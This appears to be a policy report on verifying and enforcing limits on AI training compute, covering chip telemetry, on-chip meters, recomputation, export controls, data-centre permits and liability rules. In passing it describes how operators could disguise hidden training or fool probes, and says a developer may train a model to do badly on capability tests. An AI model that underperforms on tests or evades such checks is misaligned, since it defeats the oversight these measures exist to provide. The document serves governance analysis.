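Readings from individual chips contain more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used measurements that Nvidia's chips already produce to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues report that accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the best-disguised workloads. The operator also controls the equipment that supplies these readings.

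In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a separate current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 to avoid relying on the operator's equipment. The detection software was given examples only of permitted work and flagged anything unfamiliar as suspicious. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour, so an authority would need to combine the readings or monitor only a sample of chips.

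The probe's reliability depends on the recordings of permitted work it is based on. If the operator contaminates them, the probe can miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. An inspector can test it by running known training, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the failures.

Power sensors can show that someone is training a model, but not which model or exactly how many operations the training took. Network measurements can reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to sit on every data line into and out of a data centre. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and gives inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors can later choose hashes at random and have the operator send the original data to a secure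 facility, which checks it against the declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

The design lets each side watch the hashes pass, so neither has to trust the other's processors. But somebody must still guard the building against hidden connections. A secret training run would still be possible, though the device would make it hard to get the results out. The device exists only as a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

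### Meters inside the chip

An on-chip meter would count the operations directly. The H100 already has such counters for debugging, but their firmware offers little protection against an operator who wants to falsify the total. A secure meter would add attestation, meaning the chip would sign its count, as it signs its reply to a location ping. The authority would then add up the counts from every chip in the run.

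The authority also has to know that no reports are missing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest making chips record all their work by using secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. The signed records could also show which code and data produced a model. The authority could then link the runs that contributed to one model, which it can't do from a FLOP count alone.

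James Petrie has proposed putting thousands of tiny circuits on each chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design places a separate processor beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks everything that goes in or out of the chip. This design is easier to protect, but if the processor fails, so does the whole system. Ansari found no published estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

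Security is the main difficulty. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in comparable security features on its own and AMD's chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival countries would also have to trust chips that the other might have designed or made. Ansari argues that a meter doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as it makes cheating cost companies more than compliance and leaves evidence for inspectors if a government tampers with its own chips.

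Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work began in early 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035. Experts who advised the UN board gave an even wider range of estimates. The most optimistic expected hardware verification between states to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

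### Recomputing a sample of the work

An inspector can also check declared training by repeating some of it. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, keeps the code and data, and gives the inspector hashes of them all, so that it cannot change the record later without being detected. The inspector chooses an interval and repeats the training from the weights saved at its start. If the result matches the next saved copy, that part of the record is probably genuine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the computation needed by repeating only a few layers of the network over a few steps.

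Suppose a developer divides a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 1 percent of them. If each test were perfectly reliable, repeating 300 randomly chosen intervals would have a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one false one. These repeats would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or nearly 1,000 chips running for 90 days.

Real tests are less reliable. *OVIG* (2026) explains that developers who optimise training for speed can rarely reproduce it exactly, so an inspector has to accept a close match. Baker and colleagues warn that this might let a developer fake results it never computed. Cryptographic proofs could show whether the developer did the computation, but they still require too much computing power for routine use on large models. The inspector also needs the model and its data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Under many proposals, the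 recomputing would therefore take place in a data centre that both sides guard.

A developer could pass all these tests while running a second, undeclared job. To catch this, Baker and colleagues would compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. If a site had 2.9 million chip-days available and the declared work accounted for only 2 million, the remaining 900,000 would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times the EU threshold. The authority would also need location verification or inspections to look for chips at undeclared sites.

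Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think external devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy, while new on-chip mechanisms would take several years. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

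### Limits on linking chips

An authority could prevent chips from working together on a training run instead of measuring the run. Each chip would communicate at full speed only within an approved group, and much more slowly with chips outside it. One proposal would limit outside connections to less than a gigabyte a second. A small group could still answer users' requests, but the slow links would slow down a training run that needed many groups. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting the connections, which could also prove how many chips belong to a cluster.

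Limiting the speed of communication between chips is attractive because nobody would have to inspect a developer's code or data. But no chip has such a limit, and Ansari found no analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing. A limit would also affect customers who wanted a large cluster for harmless purposes. Meanwhile, developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips.

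### What a FLOP threshold misses

Even if compute were measured perfectly, a compute threshold would become a worse guide to danger as algorithms became more efficient. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a conservative figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds a median of about tenfold, but it has few examples and describes the method as unreliable.

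If a government fixed a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and left it there for two years, these rates would have the following effects:

| Efficiency gain per year | What a run at the cap would be worth at today's efficiency | FLOP needed to match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 |
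| 6 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 900 |
| 10 times | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 |

The cap would still slow developers down. The *International AI Safety Report* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow 25-fold over the same two years. The cap would prevent that growth, though developers would still gain from better algorithms.

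A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. A common estimate is that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, but for very small runs the gain may have been only 20-fold. A strict cap might therefore also slow algorithmic progress, although 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is far larger than the runs for which researchers measured the smaller gain.

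Training spread over several sites makes the total compute harder to measure. Twenty sites with 1,600 chips each could supply the compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each would draw only about 2.3 MW. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Harack and colleagues assume that they will, and so would extend verification to small data centres, which would mean equipping and inspecting many more sites.

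Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, makes it harder to tell what chips are being used for. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that it requires less communication between chips than ordinary training, so it is easier to distribute. Much of the work is generating answers, so its power use can resemble that of inference. This extra training can also greatly improve a model with little compute.

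A training threshold also misses the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer, or from having it make many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that heavy use of such methods might give a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP the abilities of one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the developer would have to pay for the extra compute every time. But according to *Beyond Training*, no existing compute threshold creates a duty based on inference. Developers can also build on an existing model, keeping some of the benefit of its earlier training while the new run stays under the threshold.

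Lowering the threshold each year would offset better algorithms, but the authority would have to guess how fast to lower it. To keep the level of capability constant for two years, it would need to divide the threshold by four if algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, or by 36 if efficiency rose sixfold each year. Lowering it too slowly would let stronger models escape regulation, while lowering it too fast would require universities and small companies to get permission for ordinary work. Some researchers would instead raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> so that the rules continued to apply only to the largest models. That would keep the number of regulated developers manageable, but wouldn't hold the level of capability constant.

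Counting inference would close one gap but would require continuous monitoring of most of the world's AI computing. Governments could instead use a low FLOP threshold only to select models for capability tests, but each test takes time and expertise, and a developer may train a model to do badly on it. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can keep any particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would have governments use verification to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them. If governments needed more time to prepare, they could also restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms, which Baker and colleagues accept would be costly.

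## Rules on where data centres are built and who runs them

Until reliable meters exist, a government can still influence who trains large models by deciding which data centres get chips, power and permission to operate. For example, if an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, the United States can refuse an export licence for the chips. It can also give the company orders, because the company is American. Malaysia can refuse the building permit or the grid connection, and it can send officials to the site. Governments were using most of these powers in late 2026, but almost always for reasons of trade, security, energy or land use rather than to limit AI itself.

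### Permission to send chips to a country

The United States never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, its broadest attempt to decide where AI computing takes place. The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. As Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains, the rule put countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national cap on total computing power.

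A company in one of these middle countries could avoid the cap if it was approved as a "validated end user", and could then install more than six times as much computing power as the rule otherwise allowed its entire country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that approval came with conditions on access and security. The rule also limited where operators with worldwide approval could put their computing power.

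The rule was a response to Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

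In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That month, President Trump also announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Individual deals let the United States bargain with each government, but they don't limit the total computing power that goes abroad.

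The Commerce Department formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal also removed the rule's controls on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Renting chips across a border

The rule that replaced it is mainly about who uses the chips. Under the earlier controls, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. Commerce now controls these rentals by attaching conditions to the supply of the chips:

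1. Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, the supplier must find out how the centre checks its customers and whether companies from restricted countries own or control any of them.
2. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
3. If the centre cannot or will not provide the information, Commerce presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.
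4. If the centre starts serving such customers later, whoever owns or runs it must get permission, even though the chips are already installed.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch's calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. So the limit is far below what a frontier training run needs.

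A Chinese customer could try to rent slightly less than the limit from each of many data centres. It would need about 43 to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Commerce anticipated this, so it adds together sites that are linked to work as one. Using 43 sites for a single training run would probably count as linking them, but each supplier might know only about its own site.

The rule also covers intermediaries. A supplier may need a licence if, for example, the data centre's customer is a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that operators have 90 days to work out which existing arrangements need a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

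Commerce also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which licences are required, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if they file monthly reports. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved. Commerce is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the details may change.

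Congress may put similar restrictions into law. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that the bill also has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. In early December, congressional leaders cleared it for the same defence package as the Chip Security Act. If the bill passes, a future president could not drop the restrictions as easily as Trump dropped the Diffusion Rule.

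All these measures are meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals. An American company with the necessary chips can still train a model of any size in Malaysia, Texas or anywhere else. A government that wanted to limit AI development could use the same licensing system, for instance by refusing chips to any country that did not report training runs above a threshold. But export licences don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, which has more data-centre capacity than any other country.

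### Authority over the operator

The United States also has some power over data centres abroad through the companies that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far this power extends. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries in news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. By late 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States.

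American companies ran only 18 percent of the projects, but these tended to be large. Richardson and colleagues used investment value to account for each project's size, because few operators publish how many chips they have. By that measure, American companies ran 48 percent of the total, and 56 percent of the projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies ran 5 percent of the total.

They combined this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the rest, the US government has some legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's capacity (54 + 46 × 0.48). The same method gives 80 percent for AI data centres.

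These figures are rough. The study found no operator for 36 percent of the investment. If American companies ran all of those projects, their share abroad would be 84 percent instead of 48. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the dataset probably leaves out many that American companies don't run. Investment is also an imperfect guide to computing power, because construction costs differ between countries and some projects may never be built. The data end before the Gulf agreements of 2025. Synergy's 54 percent seems to come from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the largest sites of the big cloud and internet companies, so it isn't a count of AI chips.

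The study also defines operators broadly, including both companies that provide cloud services and companies that run the building. A cloud company such as Amazon knows which customer is using which chips and can close an account. Equinix, which is also on the study's list, mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. It could disconnect them, but it would know much less about their work. Legal authority over the operator therefore gives a government more control at some sites than at others.

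Still, this power has an advantage over export licensing because it applies to every chip the operator already has. Richardson and colleagues think it may be America's second most far-reaching way to influence AI development abroad, after controls on chips and chipmaking technology.

### When two governments give conflicting orders

If the United States ordered an American cloud company to stop a customer's training run in Malaysia, and Malaysia ordered the company to keep serving the customer, the company would have to disobey one of them. Both orders would have a basis in international law, because the host country has authority over what happens in its territory and the operator's home country has authority over its own companies, even abroad.

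Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim does not guarantee control. The result depends on which government can enforce its order, whether the company cooperates, and what the two countries have already agreed. They expect the United States would have to negotiate with host countries, as it has over the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that requires American companies to hand over data they store abroad. China has laws with a similar reach.

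The government that wants the training run stopped probably has a practical advantage, at least for a while. If Washington wants it stopped, the company can close the customer's account from its headquarters, and Malaysia could not easily restart the work without the company's software and engineers. Malaysia could stop a run that Washington wanted to continue by cutting off the electricity, which an order from Washington would not restore.

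An order to inspect is harder to enforce from abroad. Malaysia could keep American inspectors off the site or forbid the company to hand over its customers' records. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own rules on data and intelligence. A limit that depends on inspecting foreign data centres therefore needs the host country's agreement, whoever runs them.

Using this power too often could also weaken it. India and the European Commission already want more data centres at home to reduce their dependence on foreigners. A country that saw an American company cut off a local customer on Washington's orders would have good reason to choose a different operator next time. However, replacing the Americans would take time, since domestic companies ran projects worth only 11 percent of the investment in the study, and every AI project with published chip details used American-designed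 processors.

### Zoning, permits and electricity in the United States

A government has more ways to stop a data centre at home than abroad. Before opening one, a developer usually needs suitable zoning, a building permit, environmental permits and a grid connection. Any of the bodies that grant these can delay the project, as many did in 2026.

The largest pause was in Texas. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit data centres that wanted a connection and to connect no more until the audit was finished. More than 1,800 projects were waiting, about 90 percent of them data centres. The projects' requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Abbott said he was concerned about affordable power, a reliable grid and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott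 pauses new data centers* (2026).

Most of the 474 gigawatts will never be needed, because developers often request more capacity than they will build. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that by September, ERCOT had excluded projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first planning study and put only 66 gigawatts in its top category. Counting stalled projects therefore greatly exaggerates how much computing the pause delayed.

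Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, two campaign groups noticed in October that permits were still being approved. The agency's automated filing system had kept approving applications, so the agency suspended those permits, shut the system down and made applicants submit paper forms instead.

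The agency began issuing permits again on 16 November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed connections. Its audit reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and promised to keep projects paused until the legislature passes stricter rules.

The other main measures differ in what they stop and for how long:

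| Measure | What it stops | Duration | Legal ground | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid pause | Connecting data centres of 75 MW or more to ERCOT's grid | From 3 August, with no public end by late November | Governor's directive to utility regulators | Electricity, water, local effects |
| Texas permit pause | State air-pollution and stormwater permits | Eight weeks | Governor's directive to the environmental agency | The same audit |
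| New York | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | Up to a year from 14 July | Executive order | Electricity bills, water, noise |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building permits | Until 30 June 2027 | City council vote | Land use, time to write rules |
| Federal moratorium bill (proposed) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Until Congress passes safeguards | Federal law | Dangers of AI, jobs, energy costs, pollution |

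New York's pause was the first to cover a whole state, but AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the largest data centres were not being built there before the pause. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) counts only six projects planned in the state as of February. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

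Local voters were more decisive, favouring tighter limits in 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres that they considered on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures capped electricity demand, typically at 25 MW. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A developer might avoid that ban by using a cooling system that needs less water, and the ban would then not restrict which AI models it trained.

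The size limits would also work poorly as a limit on training. By the conversion used here, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run needs about 45 MW for 90 days, which is just below New York's threshold and well below Texas's. At a 25 MW site, the same run would take about 160 days. New York also exempts research centres and education facilities, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). These exemptions make sense for protecting the grid, since such sites usually use less power, but a rule about AI would have to cover research.

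### A federal moratorium

The main exception to the energy and land-use measures is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version. The bill's official title describes a moratorium until legislation "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". According to *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sanders' office, the bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence.

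The bill would stop developers from building or upgrading AI data centres as soon as it became law. The ban covers facilities used for AI at scale and some others above 20 MW, according to Legisletter's *Bill seeks sweeping AI data center freeze* (2026). Construction could resume only after Congress passed national rules on matters including safety, jobs, energy costs and pollution. The moratorium has no fixed end date, so a divided Congress could leave it in place for years.

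The bill is unlikely to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that most members of both parties reject a moratorium, and that Democratic Senator John Fetterman said it would give China the lead in AI. After the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, Senator Josh Hawley urged his party to back a moratorium of its own. His earlier GRID Act, introduced with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would instead make data centres supply their own power so that they don't raise other customers' bills, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

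### Adding conditions to a permit

A permit can do more than allow or forbid construction. An authority could make a developer accept conditions before it connects a data centre or lets chips into the country. For example, the operator might have to:

- identify its owners and large customers
- report how many AI chips it has installed
- let the authority fit power or network meters
- meet security standards that protect model weights from theft
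- admit inspectors and obey an order to stop a training run.

The developer has a strong incentive to agree, because a finished data centre is of little use without electricity. Texas provides some evidence for this. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reports that only 28 of 377 companies (7 percent) answered a state survey about their power and water use. When a grid connection depended on answering, ERCOT got replies from 93 percent of 465 projects, though the two requests went to different groups.

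The conditions in force or under discussion mostly serve purposes other than limiting frontier AI. Texas asks who owns and controls each project, how it is financed, and how much power and water it will use. A draft contract for connecting large power users would let the grid operator, ERCOT, and the utility commission check those users' figures, and would let ERCOT reassign some of the users' capacity in certain circumstances. Neither the Texas questions nor the draft contract requires data-centre operators to disclose what their chips compute. New York is writing environmental standards and handling AI safety separately, through the office that will apply the RAISE Act.

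Export rules come closer to regulating AI through a permit. The Diffusion Rule made validated end users accept security conditions, but the government never enforced it. The November rule makes suppliers identify data centres' customers, and requires monthly reports from American companies in the five newly restricted countries. Malaysia may go further in one respect. Its trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A chip registry could use this information.

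American state and local authorities would probably struggle to add AI conditions to data-centre permits under their existing powers. A permit condition usually has to serve the purpose of the law behind the permit. A grid regulator can demand electricity readings because it has to keep the grid stable, but a zoning board would find it harder to justify asking for a count of computing operations (FLOP). State legislatures could give these bodies wider powers, but states might then face federal opposition, since the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

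In a simpler arrangement, the grid operator would keep collecting electricity data for its own purposes and share them with a separate AI authority, which could look for signs of training and send inspectors where needed. But the grid operator would still need legal permission to share the data, and it would have no readings from off-grid sites.

### A few large sites or many small ones

AI computing is easier to inspect when it is concentrated in a few places. At 1.4 kW a chip, a one-gigawatt campus could hold about 700,000 H100s. Spreading the same computing power across 25 MW sites would require 40 sites, each with its own building to search and network connections to check. Treaty proposals to gather chips at declared sites rely on this advantage.

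The local caps on power demand could therefore make a limit on AI harder to enforce. Voters chose the 25 MW caps to protect the grid, but a developer who can't build one large campus may build several smaller ones and connect them, which would give a future AI inspectorate more sites to visit.

Large sites are also easier to attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut power and triggered fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Brookings points out that an attacker can disable a whole cluster by hitting its cooling system, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long series of attacks by cheap drones.

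Spreading chips across several sites protects them from a single strike, but it doesn't necessarily protect a model from theft, because a training run generally needs copies of the weights at each site, which gives thieves more places to try. Concentrating chips seems better for enforcing a limit in a country that can defend its data centres, because finding hidden work is one of the hardest parts of enforcement. In a region at war, an operator has good reason to use smaller sites and accept the extra inspections they require.

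### Moving abroad, leaving the grid and using what exists

A ban in one place sends some development elsewhere. Training is particularly easy to move because, unlike a chatbot, it doesn't have to give users immediate answers. Brookings describes countries competing for data centres by offering cheap energy, fast permits and subsidies. The growth of Malaysian data centres for Chinese customers shows that companies will build abroad on a very large scale when they can't get enough chips at home. Commerce has now restricted Malaysia and four other countries, and it can add more if the business moves again.

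But moving can be slow, even to a country with plenty of land and electricity. Of the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, 12 percent had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, usually because of politics, regulation or shortages of money, power, skilled workers or chips. In the Netherlands, environmental rules repeatedly caused problems.

The federal moratorium bill tries to keep data-centre construction from moving abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. This might work well while most of the world depends on American-designed chips, but it would also encourage other countries to develop their own, and it would not affect the chips they already had. A pause in a single state has no such protection, so a developer can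 build in another state instead.

Developers can also avoid a grid pause by generating their own electricity. Texas exempts data centres that do so from its grid pause, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* identifies on-site gas turbines as the obvious way round it. The state's second pause probably closed part of this gap, since gas turbines normally need air-pollution permits. The second pause ended in November, and the agency soon gave SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

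Many politicians want data centres to supply their own power. Hawley's GRID Act would require it, and Trump has asked technology companies to commit to it. This may well keep household bills down, but grid operators can't disconnect or monitor a data centre that has left the grid. The authority would have to control the gas supply or use the site's environmental permit instead. For now, a shortage of turbines limits how many data centres can generate their own power.

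Construction bans do even less to limit data centres that already exist. State laws often protect projects approved before the rules changed, and early market reports suggest that existing sites are becoming more valuable because they face less competition. On Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If used for nothing else, that capacity would be enough for nearly 700 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each.

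Existing data centres can also gain computing power without a larger grid connection, because an operator can install more efficient chips that do more computing with the same electricity. The federal bill would ban upgrades as well as new construction, but a pause on grid connections would not stop operators from replacing their chips. To stop them, a government would have to restrict the supply of chips or give orders directly to operators.

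## Making AI developers liable for harm

Export licences and building permits require an official to decide in advance what to allow. Liability law leaves that decision to the developer, who knows that a court may later order it to pay for any harm. This can change the developer's behaviour before any harm occurs. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 million, and extra testing would remove the risk. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage will do the testing if it costs less than $10 million, but one that expects to pay nothing has no financial reason to test, except perhaps to protect its reputation.

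### What a victim must prove

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What the developer can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Whether its precautions were reasonable |
| Product liability | The model had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | Whether a model is a product, and whether a safer design existed |
| Strict liability | The law covers the activity, and the activity caused the harm | Causation and the size of the loss |

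In a negligence case, the court compares what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done. Following common practice isn't always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal weight in the United States, since a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

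Product liability focuses on the model rather than the developer's conduct. American courts often expect the victim to show that a safer design was available. For a neural network, that might mean proving that a different training method would have prevented the harm, which would take expert witnesses and access to the developer's records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, expressly covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

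Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It therefore has a reason to consider whether a project is worth doing at all, as well as how carefully to do it. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but whether it covers AI development is unsettled.

### The judgment-proof problem

All three rules work badly when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $3 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But a firm worth $100 billion can't pay more than that. It expects to pay 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it rejects the precaution.

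The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth at least $300 billion. Some developers are now valued above that. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in an opinion article on Common Dreams. But a valuation mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could eliminate most of them. If Anthropic's value fell by 90 percent, it would have at most $200 billion for its victims, and its expected payment would be $2 billion, less than the cost of the precaution. Shareholders would not have to cover the shortfall, because they can lose only what they invested. Suppliers might also have claims on the $200 billion, because Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable.

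Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses past disasters to illustrate how large the damage could be. The biggest developers might be able to cover damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, an estimated $125 billion, but no company could cover the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States. Friedman adds that developers underinvest in safety because the first to market may win a dominant share.

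### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill, a draft that legislators can adapt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). These totals can be reached in one event or over any 12-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and capable of causing such harm.

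Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill would exempt universities, cloud providers and companies that only use the model, and would void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses. Developers that release a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

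The institute mainly argues that victims can't see the evidence of carelessness because it is inside the developer's laboratory. Strict liability largely solves that problem, but it doesn't increase the developer's ability to pay damages. In the worked example, the firm still expects to pay $1 billion and still rejects the precaution. None of the key provisions the institute lists would require the developer to hold insurance. As algorithms improve, dangerous models may also fall below the bill's compute threshold, and their victims would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

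### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI failure caused harm that the developer could pay for, but showed that the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that risk. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and he would drop that requirement.

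In the example, the expected harm is $10 billion but the firm expects to pay only $1 billion, leaving a gap of $9 billion. Suppose the unsafe model also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller warning incident, which the $3 billion precaution would prevent too. Punitive damages of $45 billion after such an incident would add $9 billion (20 percent of $45 billion) to the firm's expected costs, so the firm would buy the precaution.

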